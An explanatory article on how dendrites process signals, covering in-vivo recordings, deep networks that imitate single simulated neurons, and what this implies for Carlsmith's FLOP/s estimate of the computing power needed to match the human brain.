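# Dendritic computation and estimates of the computing power needed to match the human brain

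## How dendrites process signals, and how much of this is seen in living animals

Dendrites are the branches on which a neuron receives most of its inputs, and dendritic computation is the processing those branches do before a signal reaches the cell body. Neuroscientists have studied it since the 1960s. It also affects estimates of how much computing power a machine would need to match a human brain. These estimates are usually given in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. One way to make such an estimate is to work out how many FLOP/s a single neuron's work amounts to and multiply by the number of neurons, so any error in the figure for one neuron carries over to the total.

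A neuron sends its output as spikes (also called action potentials), brief all-or-nothing electrical pulses that start near the cell body and run along one output fibre, the axon. Spikes affect other neurons at synapses, the contacts where one cell passes a signal to the next, and a typical neuron in the brain receives thousands of them. The simplest useful description of such a cell leaves the dendrites out. This "point neuron" multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and fires if the sum passes a threshold:

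output = g( Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ )

Here xᵢ is the activity of input i, wᵢ is the strength of its synapse and g is the thresholding step. Each update of a point neuron with 5,000 inputs takes a computer about 10,000 FLOP, half of them multiplications and half additions. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts introduced this scheme in 1943, and many artificial neural networks still use it.

If real dendrites do more than deliver inputs to be added, the point neuron model leaves something out. How much that matters depends on whether we are estimating the computing power needed to imitate a neuron, the useful work the neuron does for the animal, or the computing power sufficient to match human performance. These can differ greatly. Simulating every air molecule around a thermostat would take a vast computer, although the thermostat's job takes one comparison. The best-known result in this area, that it took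 a deep artificial network to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron, concerns the first quantity. Whether dendrites do useful work is a biological question, and answering it starts with the physics of a branch.

### How a branch departs from addition

Even a passive dendrite, one with no voltage-sensitive channels, does not simply add. An excitatory synapse works by opening channels, and the current through them shrinks as the local voltage rises towards the level at which the current would stop. Two neighbouring synapses therefore weaken each other. For a small patch of membrane that has settled to a steady state, the voltage above rest is

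V = pE / (L + p + q)

where p is the conductance that excitatory synapses open, E the voltage at which their current stops, L the constant leak of the membrane, and q the conductance of inhibitory synapses whose own current stops at the resting voltage. Put E at 60 millivolts, L at 1 and each excitatory synapse at 0.2. One active synapse gives 10 millivolts. Two on the same patch give 17.1 instead of 20. Two on separate branches barely interact, and if we ignore what leaks away on the journey, they deliver the full 20 to the cell body.

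*Dendritic Computation* (London and Häusser, 2005) describes neurons in the auditory brainstem of birds that seem to use this effect. These cells have to fire only when signals from the two ears coincide to within 10 to 100 microseconds, and each ear's inputs arrive on a separate dendrite. With the toy numbers, a cell with a threshold of 18 millivolts would fire in response to one input from each ear but not to two from the same ear.

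The kind of inhibition in the formula, called shunting inhibition, does not change the voltage by itself. It appears only in the denominator, so it divides the excitation. With q at 1, the single synapse's 10 millivolts fall to about 5.5. The effect is also local, so an inhibitory synapse can nearly cancel excitation next to it or farther out on the same branch while barely affecting another branch. A branch with such a synapse computes something close to a logical AND-NOT (excitation and not inhibition), and the junction where branches meet acts roughly as an OR.

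Most dendrites also contain channels whose opening depends on voltage, and these can make neighbouring inputs strengthen each other. In the NMDA receptor, for example, a magnesium ion blocks the channel at rest, so a lone input gets little current through it. When several nearby synapses act together, they raise the local voltage and dislodge the magnesium, which lets more current flow and raises the voltage further. Past a certain point, this feedback triggers an all-or-nothing event called an NMDA spike, which stays within a short stretch of dendrite. As this mechanism predicts, when experimenters stimulated pairs of sites on neurons in slices of rat cortex, nearby inputs on one branch summed along an S-shaped curve, while inputs on different branches summed linearly.

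Sodium and calcium channels also produce dendritic spikes. In CA1, one of the fields of the hippocampus (a brain structure important for memory and navigation), local sodium spikes respond selectively to inputs that arrive almost simultaneously. Calcium spikes can involve far more of the cell. Pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of cortex and hippocampus, have basal dendrites near the cell body and a long apical dendrite. In layer 5 of the cortex, the apical dendrite has a separate zone where spikes can start, some 500 to 650 micrometres from the cell body. London and Häusser describe an experiment in which 1.1 nanoamperes of current into the far dendrite barely changed the voltage at the cell body. When the experimenters paired the same current with a back-propagating action potential, a spike that starts near the cell body and travels back into the dendrites, the combination triggered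 a calcium spike and the cell fired several times. Without the back-propagating spike, triggering a calcium spike took 2 nanoamperes.

Häusser and Mel (2003), in *Dendrites*, used mechanisms like these to argue that a dendritic tree contains functional compartments whose interactions add to the computing power of the neuron. They added that the number and size of the compartments depend on which function of the dendrite is being considered. London and Häusser made the same case, but thought it extremely difficult to show that a particular dendritic strategy is both necessary and sufficient for what a network computes. They offered examples like the bird's auditory neurons as strong circumstantial evidence.

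### A two-layer network inside one cell

Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, reduced the branches to a formula:

output = g( Σⱼ aⱼ s( Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ ) )

Each branch j adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through s, an S-shaped curve that stays near zero for weak input, rises steeply and then levels off. The cell body multiplies each branch's result by a weight aⱼ, adds up the products and applies g to the total to determine the cell's firing.

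A cell with four inputs shows the difference. Inputs 1 and 2 land on branch A, inputs 3 and 4 land on branch B, and every weight is 1. The cell should fire when 1 and 2 are on, or 3 and 4, and stay silent for 1 and 3, or 2 and 4. Each branch adds up its active inputs to get u and outputs s(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−10(u − 1.5))), which is about 0 for no active input, 0.007 for one and 0.993 for two. The cell body adds the two branch outputs, so it receives about 0.993 when both active inputs are on the same branch and about 0.01 when they are on different branches. Any threshold between these values, such as 0.5, makes the cell fire for the right patterns.

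No point neuron can do this, whatever its weights. To fire for the two wanted patterns, w₁ + w₂ and w₃ + w₄ must each exceed the threshold, so the four weights must add up to more than twice the threshold. But for the neuron to stay silent for the two unwanted patterns, w₁ + w₃ and w₂ + w₄ must each be at or below the threshold, so the same four weights must add up to at most twice the threshold.

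Poirazi and colleagues tested their formula on a compartmental model of a CA1 pyramidal cell, a simulation that divides the neuron into many small electrical segments and solves equations for each. They activated dozens of synapses across the apical dendrites and recorded how fast the simulated cell fired. The two-layer formula, which treats each of the cell's several dozen long, thin end branches as a subunit with an S-shaped response, predicted that rate. London and Häusser rated its predictive power as very good. Because the cell was a model, the match shows only that a short formula can approximate the output of a much more detailed simulation.

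London and Häusser noted that the formula predicts steady firing rates but not the timing of spikes, and that it leaves out electrical events that spread across the whole tree. They also noted that anatomy fixes the weights aⱼ, whereas an artificial network would learn them. The formula also requires related inputs to end up on the same branch, and Hebbian learning, in which a synapse strengthens when the cells on both sides are active together, does not obviously put them there.

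Even if a neuron were fully a two-layer network, the extra layer would add only about 5% to the computation needed for a point neuron. With 5,000 synapses spread over 40 branches, the weighted sums still take about 10,000 FLOP. Computing 40 S-shaped curves, at perhaps ten FLOP each, and doing 40 more multiplications and additions adds about 500 FLOP. If dendrites greatly increase the computing power needed, it will be because of things this formula omits.

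Dendrites came to wider attention through a different logical function, exclusive OR (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is on. A point neuron cannot compute XOR. Its threshold cannot be below zero, because the cell must stay silent when both inputs are off. Each input alone must exceed that threshold, so the two together also exceed it. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved this limitation for single-layer networks in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. A neuron with two dendrites can compute XOR, for instance if one dendrite responds to A and not B and the other to B and not A.

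In 2020 Albert Gidon, Matthew Larkum and colleagues suggested in *Science* that a single human dendrite might compute XOR. According to Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons*, they injected current into dendrites in slices from layers 2 and 3 of human cortex and saw calcium spikes much briefer than those known from rodents. More surprisingly, stronger stimulation produced a weaker response, so such a dendrite can respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both together, as XOR requires.

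However, the XOR appeared in a computer model that Yiota Poirazi and Athanasia Papoutsi built with the experimenters. The recordings came from brain slices, so they leave open whether a living brain computes XOR this way. Reproducing the function would also take little computing power, since three point neurons wired together compute XOR. Poirazi asked why a neuron would have more complicated units inside it if it could already solve the problem with two dendrites.

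### Recordings from living mice

Experiments on brain slices and simulations show what dendrites can do, but dendrites may behave differently in a living animal, where experimenters don't choose the input patterns and the surrounding chemistry changes how the channels behave. For years, researchers studied dendrites in behaving animals mostly through calcium imaging, an indirect method because calcium signals are about a hundred times slower than the electrical events that cause them. Fluorescent voltage indicators now make direct recordings possible, and the 2026 results support different conclusions.

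Noguchi, Terada and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel independent voltage computing along dendrites of CA3 pyramidal neurons*, report the most striking evidence that dendrites can act independently of the cell body. They imaged voltage along the dendrites and cell bodies of pyramidal neurons in CA3, a region next to CA1, while mice moved through virtual-reality environments for water rewards. The neurons were place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot. In familiar environments, the dendrites generally matched the cell body, according to UT Southwestern's *Dendrites may be key to learning and memory, study suggests* (2026). When the experimenters moved the reward, the cell bodies adjusted quickly, but some dendrites kept the old pattern. When they changed the whole environment, some dendrites took on a new pattern first and the cell body followed. Mesa (2026), in *Dendrites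 compute independently of cell body*, adds that the dendrites that diverged from the cell body were far from it, while nearby ones stayed tightly coupled to it. Noguchi and colleagues conclude that the dendritic tree contains "multiple independent computational units", which couple to the cell body or separate from it depending on the task.

However, a difference between a dendrite's activity and the cell body's does not by itself show that the dendrite is computing. Gabrielle Girardeau, a neuroscientist at Inserm in France who was not involved in the work, pointed out to Mesa that CA3 neurons are densely connected to one another, so a dendrite's apparent independence could come from the surrounding network. If the cells that feed a distant branch have already changed their responses to the new environment, the branch's voltage will change before the cell body's does, even if the branch only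 adds its inputs. Ruling this out would require recording a branch's inputs as well as its voltage.

Calcium imaging in the same area provides less evidence that dendrites act independently. In *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons*, Balind, Lükő and colleagues (2026) followed 34 active CA3 cells in 15 mice navigating virtual corridors. Dendrites were mostly active together with the cell body, and the match weakened with distance from it, which fits the finding that distant branches act most independently. Some fast calcium events, however, appeared to start in the dendrites. Balind and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments on awake animals, which mostly found that local dendritic activity was fairly rare.

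Voltage recordings from the cortex suggest more strongly that a neuron's dendrites act as a unit. In *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026) recorded from three to five apical dendrites of a cell at once, in layer 2/3 pyramidal neurons in the whisker area of mouse cortex. The mice were either anaesthetised or quietly awake. Voltage below the spiking threshold rose and fell largely together across the dendrites. The correlation between branches more than 300 micrometres apart was 0.73 under anaesthesia and 0.50 in awake mice. Brief events confined to one branch occurred 3.25 times a minute in awake mice, compared with 77 back-propagating spikes a minute. No local event triggered a spike at the cell body.

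These figures allow for more independence between branches than the headline result suggests. Wong-Campos and colleagues estimated that measurement noise alone would have capped the awake correlation at about 0.85, so the observed 0.50 implies real differences between distant branches. When they stimulated a single branch with light, the response stayed mostly in that branch. They infer that activity is correlated across branches mainly because the branches receive similar inputs. If so, the cell's wiring permits branches to process signals separately, even though they had little occasion to do so in a quiet, idle mouse.

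Two studies of the hippocampus during behaviour also found few dendritic events independent of the cell body. In one of them, *A dendrite-resolved, in vivo transfer function from spike patterns to dendritic Ca2+*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) imaged voltage and calcium together in 12 neurons of area CA2 while mice walked along a virtual track. In two hours of recording they counted 57 events that occurred in a dendrite but not in the cell body, all from 4 of the 12 cells. Calcium events at the cell body were 23 times as common as dendrite-only calcium events.

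For CA1, Wu and colleagues cite a January 2026 preprint by Lee and colleagues, *Dendritic excitations primarily mediate back-propagation in CA1 pyramidal neurons during behavior*. Lee and colleagues mapped voltage across neurons in mice navigating in virtual reality. The maps reduce largely to two or three electrical compartments: basal dendrites, cell body and apical dendrites. Fast dendritic spikes almost always began as back-propagating spikes. But some of these set off slower depolarisations in the apical dendrites, which then drove bursts at the cell body, so the dendrites also shaped the cell's output.

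Differences in the task may explain much of the disagreement. Noguchi and colleagues found that activity in dendrites and cell bodies matched in familiar places and differed only after something changed. The whisker-cortex mice had nothing to learn, and Wu's mice had typically trained for 10 to 14 days in the virtual-reality apparatus. Cell type may also contribute. CA2 neurons resist many of the lasting synaptic changes common elsewhere in the hippocampus, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the scarcity of local events in these neurons could be an adaptation for stable memories. Recording depth matters too, because the cortical recordings reached only 230 micrometres below the surface and covered only apical dendrites.

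The three studies that favour a unified cell also come from one laboratory, Adam Cohen's at Harvard, and share much of their method, so they are weaker evidence than three independent replications. Other voltage imaging in CA1 has found that isolated dendritic events are common. It would be rash to conclude from present evidence that every branch of every pyramidal neuron is a separate processor, and almost as rash to rule out such processors in an animal that is learning something new.

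### Firing and learning

Dendrites could matter mainly for how a neuron learns. Calcium entering a dendrite sets off the chemistry that strengthens or weakens synapses, and it spreads much less far than voltage. Wong-Campos and colleagues calculate that during a typical 100-millisecond event, calcium diffuses about 2 micrometres along a dendrite, while voltage spreads about 200. Calcium channels also respond steeply to voltage, so small differences in voltage between branches produce large differences in calcium.

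Wu and colleagues observed that when a CA2 cell fired a burst of four or more spikes on top of a sustained depolarisation, the voltage change reached all branches in similar form. But the farthest apical dendrites showed a calcium signal only 46% of the time, and one branch could show it while another did not. Branches that had been more active in the preceding tenth of a second were more likely to show it, though the correlation was weak. The researchers propose that the burst signals to every branch that the cell has fired, and that each branch's own recent input determines whether its synapses change. This would help with credit assignment, which is working out which of thousands of synapses contributed to a result.

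Evidence from place cells is consistent with a role for dendrites in learning, though some questions remain. In *Distal tuft dendrites predict properties of new hippocampal place fields*, O'Hare, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the outermost dendrites of CA1 cells take part to varying degrees when a cell forms a new place field (a location where it fires), and that this variation predicts how much information the cell's firing carries about location. In CA3, however, Balind and colleagues found that large calcium events only occasionally produced new place fields.

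Häusser and Mel's qualification about compartments applies here, because one cell can be close to a single unit for voltage but many units for calcium. An experiment on CA1 cells in slices reported a lack of electrical compartments at the level of branches. Keijser and Sadeh (2026), in *Voltage imaging as a window into neural computation*, note that this may limit what a single branch can compute. It has much less effect on what each branch can learn separately.

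For an estimate in FLOP/s, this means the extra computation goes into adjusting synapses rather than producing spikes, and it may be small. The CA2 cells had about 0.18 calcium events per second at the cell body. If a learning rule revised all 5,000 synapses at each event, using ten FLOP per synapse, it would take 9,000 FLOP each second, less than a single update of the point neuron's sum. A rule that followed the voltage at each synapse continuously would need far more. The CA2 recordings don't show which kind of rule the cells use, because they did not resolve calcium events shorter than 24 milliseconds or individual dendritic spines, the small protrusions that carry most excitatory synapses.

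## What it means that one neuron needs a deep network to imitate it

Another way to study dendrites is to look for an artificial network that turns the same inputs into the same output as a whole neuron. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, did this for a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of rat cortex and found a network seven layers deep that could imitate it. The neuron was a computer simulation, so the result compares one model with another.

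### The imitation experiment

The target was a compartmental model that Etay Hay and colleagues had published in 2011. It has realistic branches, a dozen types of ion channel and a zone in the apical dendrite that can produce calcium spikes. Beniaguev and colleagues spread excitatory and inhibitory synapses evenly over the dendrites and activated them with random spikes that did not represent sights, sounds or anything else. They varied the average spike rate over time, and changed how quickly it varied from one six-second simulation to the next, so that the training data would cover a wide range of patterns.

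The artificial network received the same input spikes as the simulated cell. For each millisecond, it had to predict whether the cell would fire and the voltage at the cell body. Accuracy is a poor measure of the spike predictions because a cell that fires once a second is silent in 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds, so a network that always predicts silence is right 99.9% of the time. Beniaguev and colleagues therefore used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

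They first tried the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron, a point neuron whose summed input leaks away over time. A network with a single hidden unit imitated it with an AUC of 0.9971. The learned weights also reproduced the rate at which the neuron's voltage decays.

The layer 5 cell was much harder to imitate. Fully connected networks, in which each unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer, failed at every depth and width the researchers tried. A temporal convolutional network, which slides the same weights along the recent history of the inputs, succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels each. It reached an AUC of 0.9911 and explained 94.6% of the variance in the voltage. For a cell firing once a second, that AUC means the network scores, on average, about 9 of the 999 silent milliseconds in each second higher than the millisecond with the spike.

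The researchers then removed the current through NMDA receptors, which makes neighbouring inputs strengthen each other. A fully connected network with one hidden layer of 128 units now did equally well, with an AUC of 0.9913. This identifies NMDA receptors as the main source of the difficulty, but removing their current affected more than the interaction between neighbouring inputs. It also shortened the cell's memory of its inputs, because NMDA current in the simulation fades with a time constant of 70 milliseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the other excitatory current. The new network also gave almost no weight to synapses at the far end of the apical dendrite, which suggests that they no longer influenced the cell's firing.

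*Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), the version published in *Neuron*, gives a depth of five to eight layers instead of seven. It also reports that the network predicted the simulated cell well for inputs far outside the training range. The network had therefore learned something general about the cell, beyond the statistics of one kind of random input.

### Smaller networks that do the same job

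Beniaguev and colleagues searched two families of networks and found a seven-layer network that could imitate the neuron. They call this depth "an upper bound of the true computational complexity", because their training may have missed a much smaller network. They released their simulated data so that others could look for one.

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, found one. They suspected that the convolutional network was large because it was badly suited to the task. Such a network keeps no running record of what has happened in the cell, so at every millisecond it has to work out the cell's state from a window of past inputs. Their Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron instead carries a small set of memory values forward from one millisecond to the next. Each memory value m follows a rule of the form

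m(t) = κ m(t−1) + λ(1 − κ) Δm(t)

where κ is the fraction of the old value that survives each step, Δm is a proposed change and λ sets how strongly the change counts. With a time constant of 25 milliseconds, κ is about 0.96. A small network with one hidden layer computes the proposed changes from the current inputs and the old memory values. In the most compact version, the model first adds up the weighted inputs on each of its branches and passes only these sums to the small network.

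This version reached an AUC of 0.9915 with 5,329 adjustable parameters, compared with about 10 million for the convolutional network. Of these, 2,925 are synaptic weights, and the other 2,400 or so capture everything else, including interactions between branches and memory of past inputs. Spieler and colleagues needed 8,104 parameters in another configuration and about 53,000 without the branch sums. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network, needed 266,000.

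| Model | AUC | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire neuron | 0.9117 | 1,280 |
| Simplest ELM neuron (one memory value, linear sum) | 0.9255 | 1,286 |
| ELM neuron with branches | 0.9915 | 5,329 |
| Seven-layer convolutional network | 0.9911 | about 10 million |

The point neuron at the top of the table performs badly. Its AUC of 0.9117 means that, at one spike a second, it scores about 88 silent milliseconds in each second higher than the average spike, ten times as many as the two models at the bottom do. So the simulated cell does depart from a weighted sum, and Spieler and colleagues found that their model got significantly worse when they removed its hidden layer. The model also needed between 10 and 20 memory values. But they could treat the summing within each branch as linear, which makes the cell look more like the two-layer formula with memory added than like a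 seven-layer network.

The ELM result also makes "depth" hard to interpret as a property of the neuron. At each millisecond the model uses one hidden layer, but its memory feeds back into that layer, so after 100 milliseconds an input may have influenced a chain of 100 steps. One could therefore call the same model shallow or very deep. Its success does depend on information about which inputs are neighbours on the dendrite, and the fit got worse when Spieler and colleagues ignored that ordering.

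Both sizes are upper bounds only for imitating one simulated cell, with random inputs and a chosen standard of accuracy. A living neuron could be harder to imitate, since the simulation leaves out much of its chemistry. For example, the simulated synapses have fixed strengths, so neither network has to imitate learning.

### Human and rat neurons

The same research group has since turned the method round. Instead of looking for a network large enough to imitate one neuron, they fixed the network and measured how badly it imitated different neurons. Their study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026, and Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2026) released the scores in *FCI neuron TCNs*. They simulated 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons from several layers of the cortex, and trained a three-layer convolutional network with 128 channels per layer on each.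 The Functional Complexity Index (FCI) converts the result into a score:

FCI = ½ log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC))

An AUC of 0.999 gives an FCI of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives 1. The human neurons averaged 0.38, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.994, and the rat neurons averaged 0.22, which corresponds to about 0.997. The two groups did not overlap. The researchers adjusted the inputs so that every cell fired about once a second. At that rate, the network assigned a higher spike probability to about six silent milliseconds per second than to the average spike for a human cell, and to about three for a rat cell.

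An earlier version of the study, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, traces the difference to the size and shape of the dendrites and to the synapses. Total dendritic surface area alone accounted for 74% of the variation in the score. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave all the cells rat synapses, the gap between the species narrowed but did not disappear. Human synapses raised the score substantially, but only when they had both the larger currents and the steeper voltage dependence that earlier work attributed to human NMDA receptors. That earlier work is not settled, and Aizenbud and colleagues cite a study that disagrees with it.

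The size of the gap is uncertain for three reasons. The simulations placed one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on every micrometre of dendrite, so a larger cell also meant more inputs for the network to process. The dendrites contained no voltage-sensitive channels, because well-tested models of these are rare. The score also depends on the network used to measure it, although the ranking of the cells stayed almost the same with two or seven layers.

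The study also shows how much the required depth depends on the set-up. One of its rat cells comes from the same published family of layer 5 models that Beniaguev and colleagues used. With different synapses, no active channels in the dendrites and a fixed firing rate, a three-layer network imitated the cell with an AUC of 0.997, well above what seven layers had achieved in their experiment.

### Why hard to imitate does not mean powerful

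The press release for the human–rat study, AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power*, states that the harder a neuron is for the network to imitate, "the more computationally powerful that neuron is". This doesn't follow. Forecasting a hurricane's path takes a supercomputer, but the hurricane isn't doing that much useful calculation.

A transistor is a closer comparison because it has a function. Simulating the electric fields and moving charges inside one requires solving equations at many points over many small time steps. But a designer can reproduce what a digital circuit computes by knowing only whether each transistor is on or off.

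A network that reproduced all of a neuron's outputs would also reproduce whatever useful signals those outputs carry. The computation needed to imitate a neuron is therefore an upper limit on the computation needed for its signalling, though not for its learning. The useful work could require far less. Spieler and colleagues make a related point about their own model, noting that neurons don't have to imitate other neurons.

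Whether a neuron uses most of its complexity in a living animal depends partly on the inputs it receives. Random inputs activate combinations of synapses that may never occur together in an animal, and in the recordings from quiet mice, different branches tended to receive similar inputs. The brain may also tolerate errors of a few milliseconds that count against a network in these experiments. On the other hand, large dendrites and their ion channels take energy to build and run, which is a reason to expect that evolution kept them for some benefit. They could help the neuron learn or stay stable, rather than respond to each input in a more complicated way.

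Recordings of natural activity give some support to simple descriptions of neurons. Lynn (2026), in *Simple Input–Output Dependencies Explain Neuronal Activity*, found that a logistic model, which adds up weighted inputs and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve, explained more than 90% of the variability in neurons' activity. The data came from the mouse hippocampus and visual cortex and from the whole brain of the worm *C. elegans*. But the model's inputs were the activity of other recorded neurons, not the signals arriving at a cell's synapses. When neurons share inputs, the activity of one can often be predicted well from the activity of the others, whatever their dendrites compute.

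### Giving a simulated neuron something to do

Training a neuron on a task is a more direct way to find out what it could contribute. Beniaguev and colleagues had suggested using their imitation network for this, and *What can a neuron compute* (2026), a preprint from the Hebrew University, carries out the idea with a method called TwinProp. Training by gradient descent requires knowing how a small change in each synapse would alter the output, which is hard to calculate in a detailed simulation of a neuron. TwinProp gets this information from a deep network that imitates the neuron with millisecond precision, and uses it to adjust the strengths of the synapses and their positions on the dendrites of a simulated rat layer 5 cell.

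Trained in this way, the simulated cell classified natural images and sounds much more accurately than a perceptron (a point neuron with adjustable weights) or a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It also solved XOR, 10-bit parity and randomly chosen logical functions. Removing NMDA currents or other voltage-dependent mechanisms, or collapsing the branching structure, markedly reduced performance. Harder tasks involved nonlinear events in more parts of the dendrites.

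This is better evidence of computing ability than the imitation experiments, because the output now has to be useful. It shows that the physics in the simulation allows one cell to do things that no point neuron can, but not that neurons in a brain do them. TwinProp calculates its adjustments by working backwards through an artificial copy of the cell, which a real neuron doesn't have. TwinProp can also move a synapse to wherever on the dendrites it works best.

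In *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation* (2021), Brendan Bicknell and Michael Häusser addressed part of this problem by deriving a learning rule from the theory of how voltage spreads along dendrites. In a detailed simulation, a pyramidal neuron using the rule learned to solve a feature-binding problem, in which it must respond to certain combinations of features but not to other combinations of the same features. Changes in synaptic strength depended on voltage, which led synapses that were active together to use the dendrites' nonlinear responses. So there is at least one plausible rule by which a neuron could learn to exploit its dendrites. But feature binding is much easier than classifying natural images, and this was again a simulation.

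Even if real neurons could learn all these tasks, the tasks themselves may need little computation. The 10-bit parity problem is a good example. The answer is 1 if an odd number of the ten inputs are on, and 0 otherwise. This sounds demanding, because changing any single input always changes the answer, and a point neuron cannot do it. But a network with ten hidden threshold units can. The first unit fires if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are on, and so on up to ten. The output unit adds the results with alternating signs:

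output = h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄ + … + h₉ − h₁₀

With three inputs on, the first three units fire and the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. With four on, it is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. This network has 121 parameters, counting every weight and threshold, including the output unit's threshold. The convolutional network that imitates the layer 5 cell has more than 80,000 times as many, and the smallest ELM version has 44 times as many. The comparison slightly favors the parity network, because the neuron has to extract its ten bits from spikes arriving over time. Still, most of what the imitation network reproduces is unnecessary for parity.

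Image and sound classification could be more demanding, but beating a perceptron doesn't show how much more. The perceptron and the integrate-and-fire neuron both lack dendrites, so they are good baselines for testing whether dendrites help. To measure the neuron's useful computation, one would look for the smallest ordinary network that matches its accuracy on the same images and sounds.

Imitating a neuron can also be easier than solving a task. Spieler and colleagues trained single ELM neurons to add two spoken digits, presented as spikes on 700 input channels. The branch version that performed well had about 67,000 parameters, roughly eight times the 8,104 that were enough to imitate the cortical cell. The researchers caution against inferring from such results what individual biological neurons can learn, especially because the training method is not biologically plausible.

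No neuron in a brain has to solve such a task alone, so it also matters what complex neurons add to a network. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, connected ELM neurons into networks and trained them to add spoken digits or to predict the next character in text from Wikipedia. For a fixed total number of parameters, networks of neurons with intermediate complexity did better than networks with a few very complex neurons or many very simple ones. On the text task, quadrupling the parameters in the main layer moved the best design from 512 neurons with 15 memory values each to 1,024 neurons with 25. Fixing the number of FLOPs instead of the number of parameters gave a similar optimum.

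These results suggest that some complexity inside each unit is worthwhile, at least in this family of networks. But adding more neurons of the same kind also improved performance, so a larger network can make up for at least some of the simplicity of its units.

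## How dendrites enter Carlsmith's estimate of brain computing power

Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, connects the computation needed to imitate one neuron to a figure for the whole brain. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder of work on AI risk, published the report because it wanted to forecast when AI systems will be able to do what people do. The report concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a million billion operations per second, is more likely than not enough to match the human brain. A V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 at the time, performs up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

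### What the estimate measures

Carlsmith estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for a machine to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, such as reviewing a scientific paper within a week. Only the relation between inputs and outputs counts, so the machine need not work like a brain. He assumes that it has enough memory and the right software, and he leaves out the computation needed to train it.

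An amount of computing power sufficient to match the brain can be far more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge when you know of only one other bridge across the river. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough, but fewer might do. If it is made of steel, no particular number of bricks is "equivalent" to it, and he thinks the idea of a FLOP/s figure equivalent to the brain is unclear for the same reason. So if dendrites do something complicated, a faithful model of the brain may need more computation, but a machine that does the same tasks another way may not.

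He uses four methods. The mechanistic method estimates the computing power needed to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to reproduce task performance. The functional method takes the computing power used by software that can already do part of the brain's work, such as some of what the visual cortex does, and scales it up to the whole brain. The limit method starts from the brain's energy supply, and the communication method starts from how fast information moves around the brain. In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he gives the most weight to the mechanistic method, which is also the one in which dendrites matter most.

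### Counting spikes at synapses

The basic budget is a product of three numbers:

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Carlsmith uses a lower spike rate than many earlier estimates, some of which were based on 100 spikes per second. He bases his rate mainly on how much energy spikes use. By one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second in each cortical neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

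The low figure of 1 FLOP per spike covers adding the synapse's weight to the receiving cell's voltage. No multiplication is needed, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. The high figure of 100 allows for complications such as the rise and fall of the current at a synapse, for which another researcher had allowed 40 FLOP. A synapse that receives no spike adds nothing to the estimate, whereas a point neuron in an artificial network usually multiplies and adds every input at every update, including the zeros.

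Computing when neurons fire can take more FLOP than processing their inputs, even though the brain has only about 10¹¹ neurons, at least a thousand times fewer than synapses. A model may have to compute every millisecond whether each neuron fires, while a typical synapse receives at most about one spike per second. Suppose a neuron has 5,000 synapses and each receives one spike per second. Five spikes then arrive in an average millisecond, and processing them takes 5 FLOP at the low rate of 1 FLOP per spike. A simple spiking model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP to compute what the cell does in that millisecond.

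Carlsmith compares several models of the firing decision:

| Model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial network, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |
| Seven-layer imitation network | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |

The Hodgkin–Huxley model describes a cell's ion channels with differential equations but treats the whole cell as one electrical compartment. Carlsmith thinks that using it for every neuron would be more than enough, and takes its figure of 10¹⁷ as the top of his range for firing decisions. Paul Christiano, a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, suggested that a model could use less computation by collecting inputs over many milliseconds and then computing the cell's spikes for the whole period at once.

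Only the last row of the table includes dendrites, and its value is 20,000 times that of the row above. The estimate of the brain's computing power therefore depends heavily on whether dendrites need anything close to that much computation.

### Why the shape of a tree may keep the cost down

Dario Amodei, then another advisor to Open Philanthropy and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, suggested a general reason to expect dendrites to add little to the computing power required. Many forms of dendritic computation amount to adding up a group of inputs and passing the sum through a nonlinear function, like the S-shaped curve in the two-layer formula. Dendrites form a tree, so signals merge on their way to the cell body. A tree with 1,000 inputs has at most 999 points where signals merge. If each point applies one nonlinear function, there can't be more functions than inputs.

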